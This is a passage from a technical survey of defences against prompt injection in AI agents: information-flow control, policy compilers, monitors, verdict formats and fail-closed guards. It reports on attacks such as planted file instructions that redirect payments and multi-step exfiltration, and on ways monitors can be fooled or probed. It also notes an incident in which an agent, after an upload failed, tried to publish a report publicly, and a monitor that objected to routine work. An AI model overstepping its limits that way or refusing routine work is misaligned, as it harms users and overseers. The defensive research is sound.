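Jacob and colleagues tested their design on shopping, calendar and bug-fixing agents, and no planted instruction succeeded. For the shopping agent, a quarantined model reads each product review and gives it two scores from 0 to 10, which together carry 6.9 bits. The agent sees only the median scores and the number of reviews, so one planted review has little effect. A hundred fake reviews full of praise could still mislead the agent without containing any instructions, but Jacob and colleagues don't try to defend against false information.

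### What the limits cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals set in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. They paired each task with every attack goal from the same setting, planted the attacker's instructions in data the agent would read, and averaged the results over five runs.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, none succeeded against either. The checks are therefore enough for security on this benchmark, and hiding data in variables mainly helps the agent stay useful under them. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

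| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Performance drops most in Banking and Slack, where the right action depends on what the agent reads in over 40% of tasks. Many of the banking failures were intended. For example, the policy blocks payments that a file tells the agent to make, even if the user asked the agent to follow the file. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variables, which o1, a reasoning model, used better. Without policy checks, FIDES with o1 was only 6.3% behind the ordinary agent. Both models are old, so current ones may lose less performance.

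Two choices limit what this experiment can establish. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels covered every attack route in it. A company labelling its own data has no such list of attacks to work from. They also left constrained decoding out of the tested version because most tasks didn't need it, so the results provide little evidence about whether one-bit answers are safe or useful. Developers can now use FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

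CaMeL's policy checks also reduce the number of tasks it completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policy checks and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, completed runs fell from 34 to 18. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop is large.

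CaMeL's security figures vary more. In the runs that Garby and colleagues completed with policy checks on, every attack failed. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL across AgentDojo, and the most effective group of attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with one model and 36% with another. Each team was testing a competitor to its own system, and the two used different models and attacks, so neither result is a reliable general figure for CaMeL.

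### What LLMbda proves

Garby and colleagues also found places where CaMeL's tracking can leak one bit, including one that could reveal a whole secret through repeated attempts. CaMeL has no proof that rules out such leaks, so the researchers designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every step of a program updates the labels. A program can open a separate conversation with a model or clear an existing one, so developers can write the two-model pattern themselves instead of relying on a fixed architecture.

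Their main theorem, which they proved in Lean, is a form of noninterference: data that an observer isn't allowed to see can't affect what the observer does see. Language models give random answers, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs of a program whose inputs differ only in hidden data, and let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities that the observer sees result x in each. Ideally μ and ν would be equal. But a program may run forever, or a policy check may stop it, and whether this happens can depend on a secret. The theorem therefore establishes that some ω exists, with total probability at most 1, such that

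μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every result x.

If both runs always finish, μ and ν must be equal. Otherwise, the differences between μ(x) and ν(x) over all results x add up to at most the sum of the two runs' probabilities of not finishing. For example, if one run always finishes and the other fails to finish 10% of the time, the differences add up to at most ten percentage points, which could all fall on a single result.

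The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't make secret data public, though it doesn't show that the endorsement was wise. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of n categories, and the program endorses the category for use as the subject of a reply. The sender can then control at most log₂ n bits of the subject, provided the program restricts the answer to those categories.

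A third theorem shows that the interpreter, the program that runs these agents, follows the language's mathematical definition. The theorem assumes that a model's answers follow fixed probabilities for any given conversation. The proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the model over the network. It also doesn't cover real banks and mail servers, because the theory treats all tools and data as part of the program. Developers must also label every source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. If they do, even a model working against its user can't get around the policy, unless its plan contains an endorsement.

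Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, tests its plan on simulated data until the plan works, then runs it on the real data. With GPT-5.2 and enforcement on, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policy checks. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding endorsements blocks this attack, but it reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

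About two-thirds of the attacks in this test needed a tool that the agent's plan would never include, so the two-model pattern was generally enough to stop them. The remaining third are a better test of the labels.

### What PACE adds about the origin of values

Data loses its label if it passes through a tool that doesn't track labels. PACE therefore keeps its own record of the session. Just before each tool call runs, it compares every argument with earlier values and records each argument's origin separately. If a bank account number first appeared in a supplier's email, PACE can link the payment to that email even though the agent typed the number itself.

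Permission comes from a grant that software creates from the user's authenticated request. The grant sets limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration, and nothing a model writes can create or widen it. PACE then checks whether untrusted or protected data has a recorded path to a harmful effect, and whether the grant covers everything the call would do. Santos-Grueiro's rules for individual fields have a similar purpose, but PACE also follows values across the whole session.

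PACE recognises exact copies and some standard encodings, but can miss paraphrased, translated or split-up text. Li and colleagues say that their guarantees fall short of noninterference, and that a refusal also reveals information. The version they tested is looser than the one their proofs cover, because it can restore a call that the path check blocked if the grant covers the call.

On AgentDojo, the most effective group of attacks succeeded 0% to 8% of the time against PACE, depending on the model, compared with 48% to 100% against an undefended agent. The agent completed nearly as many tasks with PACE as it did without it. A separate test on a smaller set of cases measured each check alone. Both the path check and the permission check stopped every AgentDojo attack, but the path check cut completed tasks from 77% to 14%, while the agent still completed 65% with the permission check.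 This is evidence against blocking every path from untrusted text, at least when the user's request makes clear what the agent may do.

### When one bit is too much

A message's capacity depends on how many answers are possible, not on what is at stake. A yes-or-no answer can release a payment of ten euros or a million. Costa and colleagues correctly argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a planted instruction, but an attacker may only need to change the answer.

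Their own example also shows how easily a designer can undercount the information that gets through. An agent asks whether an email requests a meeting and receives a one-bit answer. If the answer is yes, a quarantined model extracts the details, which go into the calendar through a hidden variable. The email has one bit of influence over whether to create an event, but much more over the date and the guest list. For a payment, the details might include the bank account. The designer therefore must count what reaches the executor as well as what reaches the agent. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy can require trusted arguments too.

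The best reply to the objection about stakes is that a designer can inspect a short list of options in advance, which nobody could do for every possible 140-character memo. If the office agent can only choose among 40 genuine invoices, and the ledger supplies the amounts and accounts, the worst it can do is pay a real bill at the wrong time. If an option is too dangerous, the designer can remove it or require a person's approval. Willison describes a similar design in which an agent collects this month's invoices for the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is relevant. A thousand files produce a thousand bits, but the author of one file controls only one of them, and the likely harm is that accounting receives a file it didn't need.

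Correct labels are harder to guarantee. FIDES infers who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone might have shared it more widely. CaMeL's users have to write policies and keep them up to date, and Willison doubts that most people can do this well. Garby and colleagues make each exception an explicit `endorse` command that a reviewer can find. In Randori, however, the model writes these commands. It does so before reading any untrusted data, but it could still endorse too much.

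Some work doesn't fit into small messages. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that writing the whole plan first works poorly for long tasks such as software engineering, because the agent has to keep reading results and changing its approach. Even a simple question, such as a contributor's full name, may need a free-text answer. *Untrusted Content Masking* handles this by showing the user the question, the source and the proposed answer, which the user can approve, reject or edit. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies information-flow control to an agent's shell commands, also sends policy violations for approval. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats finding another way to finish a blocked task as a separate research area.

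Frequent approvals bring back the problem of users who click "OK" without reading. The office agent can avoid this when it pays invoices, because the job only requires a choice among 40 options. If the company also wants it to negotiate with suppliers by email, the agent needs to write free text, which a limit of a few bits would prevent.

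## The case for monitors that read meaning as well as form

Suppose a fraudster bills the company for goods nobody ordered, and a clerk enters the bill in the ledger as invoice 4417. The office agent asks to pay it. The number is one of the 40 on the list, the ledger supplies the amount and the account, and the approval covers exactly the payment that is made. The money goes to the fraudster even though the grammar, the binding and the limit on capacity all work as designed.

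A monitor that receives only the request `PAY 4417 250.00 EUR` must give the same verdict whether the invoice is genuine or forged, because the characters are the same in both cases. A better grammar would not change this, and O'Connor's CBCL has the same limit.

Strict parsers and constrained decoding get rid of malformed requests, so well-formed requests cause a larger share of the harm that remains. In Santos-Grueiro's comparison of 192 cases, a schema alone stopped none of the unauthorised actions.

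### What a monitor needs besides the request

A monitor may need the user's purpose, the agent's earlier steps and the likely effect of the action to tell a good payment from a bad one. In an example from *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), sending money is right if the user asked the agent to refund whoever paid them last week, but theft if the user asked for a summary of their inbox.

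| Added input | What it can reveal | What comes in with it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's purpose | The user wanted a summary, not a payment | Free prose, which may be vague |
| Earlier steps | The account number came from an email | Text that outsiders wrote |
| The likely effect | A private file would leave the company | A prediction, or a record of the system's state, that may be wrong |

Each addition to what the monitor reads widens the channel again. A choice among 40 invoices carries 5.3 bits, while a 2,000-character email can carry about 13,000. If the monitor is a language model, the email can include text meant to persuade it to approve, which is why Anthropic keeps tool results away from its monitor.

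The extra input is less risky if fixed code reads it. In Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues built mostly at Google, a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy's checks later compare values from outside data. Those values can't change the checks, though a false one can still pass.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

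*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary, but sending the file breaks the user's restriction. A monitor can't detect this from the last request alone, because the problem is how the agent made the file.

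Their remedy is the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A trusted program records every tool call and its effects, ignoring the agent's own account, and tracks which files came from which. If the agent writes a file z′ after reading files z₁ to zₖ, the ancestry of the new file, L(z′), includes the ancestry of all the files it read:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

This is cautious, since the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it. Ancestry alone can't settle the auditor's case, because a genuine table of totals also comes from the raw rows. The user's policy therefore has to specify how the data may be transformed as well as who may receive it, and the monitor compares that policy with what the agent did to the data.

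Before a consequential action, the monitor returns "unknown" if its record is incomplete, "violation" if the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps would break the policy, and "allowed" otherwise. If a person has to decide, the approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact call. It also explains in a sentence or two what the call and the earlier steps would do together, with links to the recorded events.

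Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen shows | Harmful requests approved, of 120 | Harmless requests approved, of 120 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 | 110 | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 52 | 108 | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 39 | 105 | 38.6 s |
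| The same facts, arranged as a ledger | 29 | 103 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging it as a ledger is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 whether they used the ledger or the log. Real approvers might also do worse than these volunteers, because they would see harmful requests far less often and have less reason to stay alert.

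The monitor can also block actions without human review. When it blocked every action it labelled "violation" or "unknown", harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its memory of earlier steps.

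This is good evidence that a monitor needs history. It's weaker evidence for learned monitors (classifiers and language models), because the monitor tested here applies fixed checks and doesn't call a language model. The monitor also needs a complete record. When part of the record was missing, blocking every "unknown" cut the completion rate of harmless runs to 76.7%.

### AgentTrust: fixed rules with a second opinion

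In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) measures what a language model adds to a set of rules. AgentTrust receives each action as a record of its type, tool, description, parameters, raw text, session identifier and time. It rewrites shell commands in a plainer form, searches for 42 risk patterns, applies 170 rules and looks for seven dangerous sequences of steps. A language model can then review the unclear cases.

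AgentTrust's verdict on an action is "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". Actions marked "allow" or "warn" run, and "review" passes the decision to a person or another policy. If AgentTrust crashes or can't reach its language model, it returns "review". However, an action that matches no rule or pattern runs unless the developer changes the default.

Yang tested it on 300 scenarios written during development and on another 630. In the next table, a miss is an action that should have been blocked but got "allow" or "warn". A false alarm is a safe action that got anything other than "allow". The language model was DeepSeek-V3. In the combined version, it reviewed every action that the rules had not blocked.

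| Monitor | Misses, 300 scenarios | False alarms, 300 scenarios | Misses, 630 scenarios | False alarms, 630 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 5.4% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Language model only | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Rules and language model | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The rules alone gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of the smaller set and 95.4% of the larger one, though Yang elsewhere gives 96.7% for the larger set. Adding the language model lowered these figures to 88.0% and 90.5%, even though it almost eliminated misses. Yang attributes the drop to safe actions outnumbering dangerous ones, but the larger set has 188 safe actions and 344 dangerous ones. On that set, the model prevented about 21 misses and added about five false alarms, so the drop must come from other errors, probably stricter verdicts on actions that deserved a warning. Overall accuracy is therefore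 a poor guide to whether adding the model is worthwhile.

These tests also favour fixed rules. Yang labelled the smaller set with a rubric based on whether an action is reversible, how far its effects reach and whether it involves passwords or keys, and fixed rules can approximate all three. For the larger set, Yang added rules after seeing which scenarios the software had missed. Each scenario is a single action with no history, so the component that looks for dangerous sequences had no measurable effect.

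Yang inspected nine wrong verdicts from a run without the language model. Avoiding three of them would have required a list of genuine software packages, two depended on what data a command was sending, and four involved heavily disguised commands. A learned monitor can also err by being too cautious when it lacks context. The language model objected to routine work, such as copying files to a test server, because it had no information about the project.

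### The formalists' reply: turn the policy into code

Many decisions that seem to require judgement may follow written rules that nobody has programmed. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a company's policy document into rules for a guard.

The compiler splits the document into clauses. A language model then matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools it should govern. The compiler does this five times, checks every candidate rule with ordinary code, and keeps the rules that a majority of the runs produce. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool whenever the reservation is in basic economy. While the agent is working, a guard enforces these rules without a language model. The guard gets its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so it ignores an agent's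 statement that the user agreed.

The checks look for rules that can't work. One candidate rule turned a shop's requirement to identify the customer first into a ban on every tool until identification, including the two tools that identify customers. Enforcing it would have stopped every conversation. Other candidates depended on a value that the tool doesn't receive, or on a tool that doesn't exist. The compiler repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for an airline and 7 of 53 for the shop for such reasons. In a separate test with all the checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

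This verification is much weaker than the proofs behind a verified parser, because it shows only that a rule can operate, not that it means the same as the policy. Yu and colleagues therefore also replay the rules on recordings of earlier sessions. One telephone company's policy said to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule banned requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The rule passed every structural check, yet it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in the successful recorded sessions.

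In simulated customer service, the surviving rules cut the share of changes to company records that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Yu and colleagues measured this with separate, hand-written rules covering 16 airline clauses and 11 shop clauses, so the figures don't cover all of either policy. The figures also depend on a strict reading that requires a new confirmation for every change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline's starting figure is 36.8%. The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the guard on, but it completed slightly more tasks.

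On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the guard reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent an injected payment to someone already in the account's history. The rules allowed these payments because the payee was known. Yu and colleagues say that closing this gap would require tying each payment to a request for that particular payment.

In Slack, the same approach cut the agent's completion of harmless tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Users there often ask an agent to open a link or message a channel that it has to find by reading. The rules accept only targets that the user named, so they reject a genuine link in a colleague's message as they would a planted one.

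### Policies that resist translation

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reports four kinds of requirement that fixed checks could not enforce: the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, one airline policy bars the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, so somebody has to decide what counts as asking. A developer could instead block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". That rule is easy to check, but it refuses a customer who asks for "something for my trouble".

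*StateGate* (2026) also excludes matters of taste and trade-offs from the constraints that code can take over. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) gives flattery as an example of behaviour that only probabilistic methods can police.

Clauses that look simple can also produce faulty rules. NOMOS's basic-economy rule blocked customers from upgrading their cabin while keeping the same flights, although the airline's policy permits this. In a travel test, a clause required the user to have requested the title and participants of any calendar event. The compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change, and one attack got through.

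When a requirement can be written as code, leaving it to a model's judgement is hard to defend. Hong and colleagues put an airline's full policy in GPT-5's instructions, and in 20% of tasks the agent still broke rules that code could enforce. Adding code checks made those violations impossible, and the agent completed 70% of tasks instead of 68%. Yu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used a language model to review their hand-written checker. In 30 of the 77 cases where the two disagreed, the model was wrong about facts in the record, such as whether a flight had already departed.

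### What share of harm does form alone catch?

Both sides accept that some harmful requests need judgement, but they disagree about how many. The available figures measure different things.

| Source | What the percentage counts | Share handled by fixed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 126 written requirements for three specialised agents | 74% |
| Yang | 344 dangerous actions, rules only | 94% |
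| Hossain and colleagues | 120 violations, two-thirds of them cumulative | 89% |
| Tiffany and colleagues, AgentDojo | 949 attacks on short tasks | 93–95% |
| Tiffany and colleagues, Toolathlon | 212 attacks on long tasks | 65% |

Hong and colleagues' figure counts every requirement equally, whether agents break it daily or never. Nearly half of the requirements come from a medical policy that language models wrote for the study. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and found that 61% state no policy, so there is nothing in them to translate into checks.

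Tiffany and colleagues come closest to addressing the question. They assume that the agent is fully under an attacker's control and that any language model checking its requests approves them all. They then look for a sequence of tool calls that the policy permits and that achieves the attacker's goal. Their policies did much better on AgentDojo than on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with over 600 tools. Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, whereas the Toolathlon attacks use the task's own tools and data. One Toolathlon attack changes a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation while the agent is compiling interview feedback.

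Even these figures depend on judgement. A language model had to understand the user's request to write each policy. It did this before the agent started, when no outsider could influence it. That timing is a security advantage, but it doesn't show that grammar alone is enough.

None of the five figures comes from harmful requests in ordinary use. Anthropic's test on real overeager actions used the right kind of data, but it measured a learned monitor, so it doesn't show how many of those actions a set of fixed rules would have caught.

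A better experiment would start with requests logged from working agents, in their natural proportions. Reviewers who know how each case turned out would label the harmful ones, and the people writing the formal policies would finish before seeing any of the requests. Researchers could then compare a grammar, fixed rules with access to records and earlier steps, and a learned monitor that also reads the surrounding text. All three would need the same rate of false alarms, since a monitor can catch every harmful request by refusing everything. The share of harmful requests that only the learned monitor catches would estimate the share that needs judgement. The researchers should also add up the losses, because one forged invoice can cost more than a hundred small mistakes.

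How much useful work an agent loses will probably depend on its job. NOMOS lost little in banking and most of it in Slack, so a single percentage for all agents would be misleading.

### Form first, then meaning

The two approaches fit together if the formal check runs first and a learned monitor receives only its parsed output. For the office agent, the gateway would parse the request, look up the invoice and refuse anything that breaks a fixed rule. It would then pass a small object to the learned monitor:

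```
{"tool": "pay_invoice", "invoice": 4417, "amount": "250.00",
 "currency": "EUR", "supplier_added_days_ago": 3,
 "purchase_order": false, "task": "Pay what is due this week"}
```

A supplier that appeared three days ago and has no purchase order is suspicious. A fixed rule against paying without a purchase order would also block rent payments, so it is reasonable to use judgement here. The learned monitor can refuse the payment or refer it to a person by giving a short answer in a fixed format, but it can't approve anything that the formal check refused.

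Tiffany and colleagues build this restriction into Sapien. If a user wants an agent to summarise a document and email it to Alice, the formal policy allows one email, to Alice's address, after the agent has read the document. A language model then compares the document with the email and decides whether the summary is faithful. Someone who misleads that model can spoil the summary but can't change the recipient. Sapien completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an unrestricted agent.

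*ToolGuardian* (2026) reports encouraging results from a language model that received standardised facts about a tool, an explicit policy and a fixed answer format instead of raw code. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model answers small yes-or-no questions about what an agent did, and a logic solver combines the answers into a verdict. The model does not have to track many conditions at once, but one wrong answer can still lead to a wrong verdict.

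The parsed object can leave out a fact the monitor needs. If the invoice describes goods the company never buys, a learned monitor that receives only the amount and the supplier can't detect the problem. Adding the description helps, but it also lets the fraudster write text that the monitor will read. Where possible, designers can add facts as typed values, such as a product category from the company's own list, but someone still has to assign the category correctly.

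Two layers also protect less than their separate error rates suggest. Fixed rules that miss 6% of harmful requests and a learned monitor that misses 20% would together miss 1.2% if their errors were independent. The errors often won't be independent, because both layers rely on the same records. Yu and colleagues warn that a rule that accepts past payees is only as reliable as the process that writes the payment history. False alarms also increase, since either layer can refuse a harmless request.

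The policy may also be wrong. *ToolGuardian* cautions that a bad rule or a missing exception will still produce a bad decision. A vague instruction such as "sort out the invoices" gives Sapien little detail, so it writes a broad policy. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. That would help with the forged invoice only if the person looked beyond the ledger, for example by asking the warehouse whether the goods arrived.

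## How a monitor's verdict should be written and read

A learned monitor can correctly judge an invoice to be forged and still fail to stop the payment. If it writes "I would not ALLOW this without a purchase order" and the guard searches the reply for the word ALLOW, the guard will approve the payment. The verdict therefore needs its own small formal language, just as the request does.

### Four kinds of answer

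Developers get verdicts from language models in four main forms: prose that a program searches for a keyword, a structured object with a field for the decision, a single token from a fixed set, and a probability that a program compares with a threshold.

When a model answers in prose, its measured performance depends partly on how the answer is extracted. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt took one model's recorded answers to a word puzzle and changed only the program that extracted them. Measured accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with a second language model, and 61% with a set of looser patterns. Many of the answers marked wrong were correct but in an unexpected form, such as "e-S-S-E" for "ESSE". In one pilot study for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick the better of two answers and could not extract a verdict from about 24% of its free-text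 replies. The main study switched to an enforced format.

Structured objects work better, although models often wrap them in other text. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included a requested JSON object somewhere in the reply, but only a few consistently returned JSON alone. A guard that searches the reply for the object needs a rule for replies that contain two. Still, compliance can be nearly perfect. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one judge graded 486,620 answers about cybersecurity, and fewer than 0.01% of its replies needed a more tolerant parser.

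If a monitor gives its verdict as a single token, the developer doesn't have to search the output for it and can choose how probable "Unsafe" must be before a text is flagged. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, started the model's answer for it with `{"classification": "` and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. This worked much better than asking the model how confident it was. On several datasets, stated confidence caught no unsafe texts once the threshold was strict enough to limit false alarms to 1%. But some providers don't reveal token probabilities.

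Products combine these forms. Meta's Llama Guard, an early safety classifier from 2023, answered "safe" or "unsafe" and added category codes for unsafe text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that read a developer's written policy along with the content, then return a conclusion and their reasoning. Whoever runs the model chooses the form of the conclusion. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a library that tells the model to end its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. A sample policy in Groq's *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* asks for a JSON object containing both the decision and the reasoning, so a guard written for one of these formats would fail on the other.

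The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode starts with a single yes or no, where "yes" means block and "no" means allow. A developer who took "yes" for permission would reverse every decision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor has since launch also been given information on whether code is about to go to a public destination and whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work. Ordinary software can look up these facts, so they add context without making the monitor read more of the agent's prose.

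### A verdict for the payment

For the office agent, the verdict can be one line with three parts:

```
verdict   →  decision " " hash " " expiry
decision  →  "ALLOW"  or  "DENY"  or  "ESCALATE"
hash      →  64 characters, each from 0 to 9 or a to f
expiry    →  one digit from 1 to 9, then nine digits from 0 to 9
```

The expiry time counts seconds from the start of 1970, a common convention in computing. With most of the hash left out, an approval looks like this:

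```
ALLOW 3f9a...c07e 1796428860
```

Each decision word names the action the guard should take, which avoids the ambiguity of "yes". The guard accepts only exact spellings such as "ALLOW", so "allow", "ALLOWED" and "ALLOW." are all invalid.

The model writes only the decision. A small wrapper program adds the expiry time and the hash of the request that the model judged, then signs the line. The wrapper supplies the hash because a language model could miscopy its 64 characters. This division also limits the model's contribution to about 1.6 bits. The gateway puts a new serial number in each request before hashing it, so an old approval isn't valid for a later attempt at the same payment.

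ESCALATE refers the request to a person. People who approve many requests stop reading them, so escalating everything doubtful is less safe than it may look. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an accountant with the company's money, but the decline is still a good reason to use ESCALATE sparingly. Fixed rules can handle the predictable cases. In Claude Code, Anthropic applies rules that always deny or always ask before it consults the learned monitor.

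### When no valid verdict arrives

Monitors crash, networks lose messages, and models sometimes write something other than a verdict. Claude Code's hooks let an action go ahead by default in some of these cases. A payment guard should instead fail closed, meaning anything other than a valid ALLOW stops the payment.

| State of the request | What happens | What the guard does | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
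| Waiting for the monitor | A valid ALLOW arrives in time, with the right hash | Closes the request, then passes it to the executor | Closed |
| Waiting for the monitor | A valid DENY arrives | Refuses the request | Closed |
| Waiting for the monitor | A valid ESCALATE arrives | Shows the request to a person and sets a new deadline | Waiting for a person |
| Waiting for the monitor | The verdict is malformed, expired, unsigned or for another hash | Refuses the request and raises an alert | Closed |
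| Waiting for the monitor | The deadline passes | Refuses the request | Closed |
| Waiting for a person | The person approves this exact request in time | Closes the request, then passes it to the executor | Closed |
| Waiting for a person | The person refuses, or the deadline passes | Refuses the request | Closed |
| Waiting for a person | Another verdict arrives from the monitor | Logs it and keeps waiting | Waiting for a person |
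| Closed | Any verdict arrives, even a copy of a valid ALLOW | Logs it | Closed |

One row is easy to forget. If the monitor sends ESCALATE and then ALLOW, the later message must not replace the person's decision.

Fatmi's checkpoint similarly moves each action from no decision to a pending decision and then to a final one, in a single step that parallel programs can't interrupt. In 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop, it denied or deferred the action every time.

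A system that fails closed makes no payments while its monitor is down, and a monitor whose verdicts failed to parse 24% of the time would block nearly a quarter of all payments. This is a strong argument for an enforced format. Developers may also want to ask the monitor again when a verdict is missing or doesn't parse. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) retried up to twice when a reply contained no verdict, which is harmless in a benchmark.

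Asking a guard model again can be risky because it may answer the same question differently. Ayyagari ran each judge ten times on identical inputs, with the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on one benchmark flipped at a rate of 4.9%, or about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts flipped only 0.13% of the time. These judges were comparing written answers, so the figures may not carry over to payments. If a monitor wrongly allows a certain bad request 5% of the time and the agent gets three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The wrapper may therefore retry once after a crash, when there is no decision to overturn, but never after DENY. The gateway should also recognise a refused payment resubmitted under a new serial number.

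### Why reasons belong in the log

An explanation from the monitor helps the people who maintain it. The explanation can reveal that the monitor misread a policy or that the ledger lacked a purchase order. The guard can't use any of this, because it only passes or stops requests.

Sending the explanation to the guard anyway would create new ways to fail. If one JSON object holds both the decision and the reasoning, a single unescaped quotation mark in the reasoning can make the whole verdict invalid. The reasoning may also mention several answers before the final one, or contain no final answer. In an example from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a model named the correct category of software flaw, then contradicted itself and never committed to an answer. The judge correctly recorded no answer, but a keyword search would have found the correct category.

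The explanation may be inaccurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they are applying. If the reasoning supports refusal but the decision is ALLOW, the guard still has to follow the decision. The mismatch should trigger an alert in the log for another program or a person to investigate. The wrapper can send the decision and the reasoning to different places, with the request's hash on both so that an investigator can match them later.

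### What a refusal should tell the agent

The agent needs to know that its request failed, and usually something about why. If the request broke the grammar, the gateway can return a full explanation, such as "the amount needs two decimal places", because the grammar isn't secret and the explanation lets an honest agent correct the request. The same applies to most fixed rules.

When the learned monitor refuses a request, however, an honest agent can learn from a detailed reason, but a hostile one can use it to write a more convincing request. Revealing the monitor's score would be worse, because the agent could make small changes to the request and see how the score changed. If the monitor has read the invoice and explains its refusal in free prose, it might also quote the supplier's text, including any planted instructions, and the agent would then receive them from a source it trusts.

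When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, which suits a programming tool whose mistakes are mostly honest. Anthropic points out that a false alarm then leads to only one retry, since the agent usually finds another way. But looking for another way can be dangerous. In one incident at the company, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that attempt and asked the user what to do.

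For payments, four fixed messages would be enough: the request is malformed, it breaks a named rule, the monitor refused it, or a person is reviewing it. Apart from the details of errors and rules, each refusal carries at most two bits of information. The message for a monitor's refusal should also say that the agent must not try to pay the invoice by another route, because "refused" alone could mean either that the payment is forbidden or that the method failed. After several refusals, the system should turn to a person, as Claude Code's auto mode does. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the process instead.

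### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

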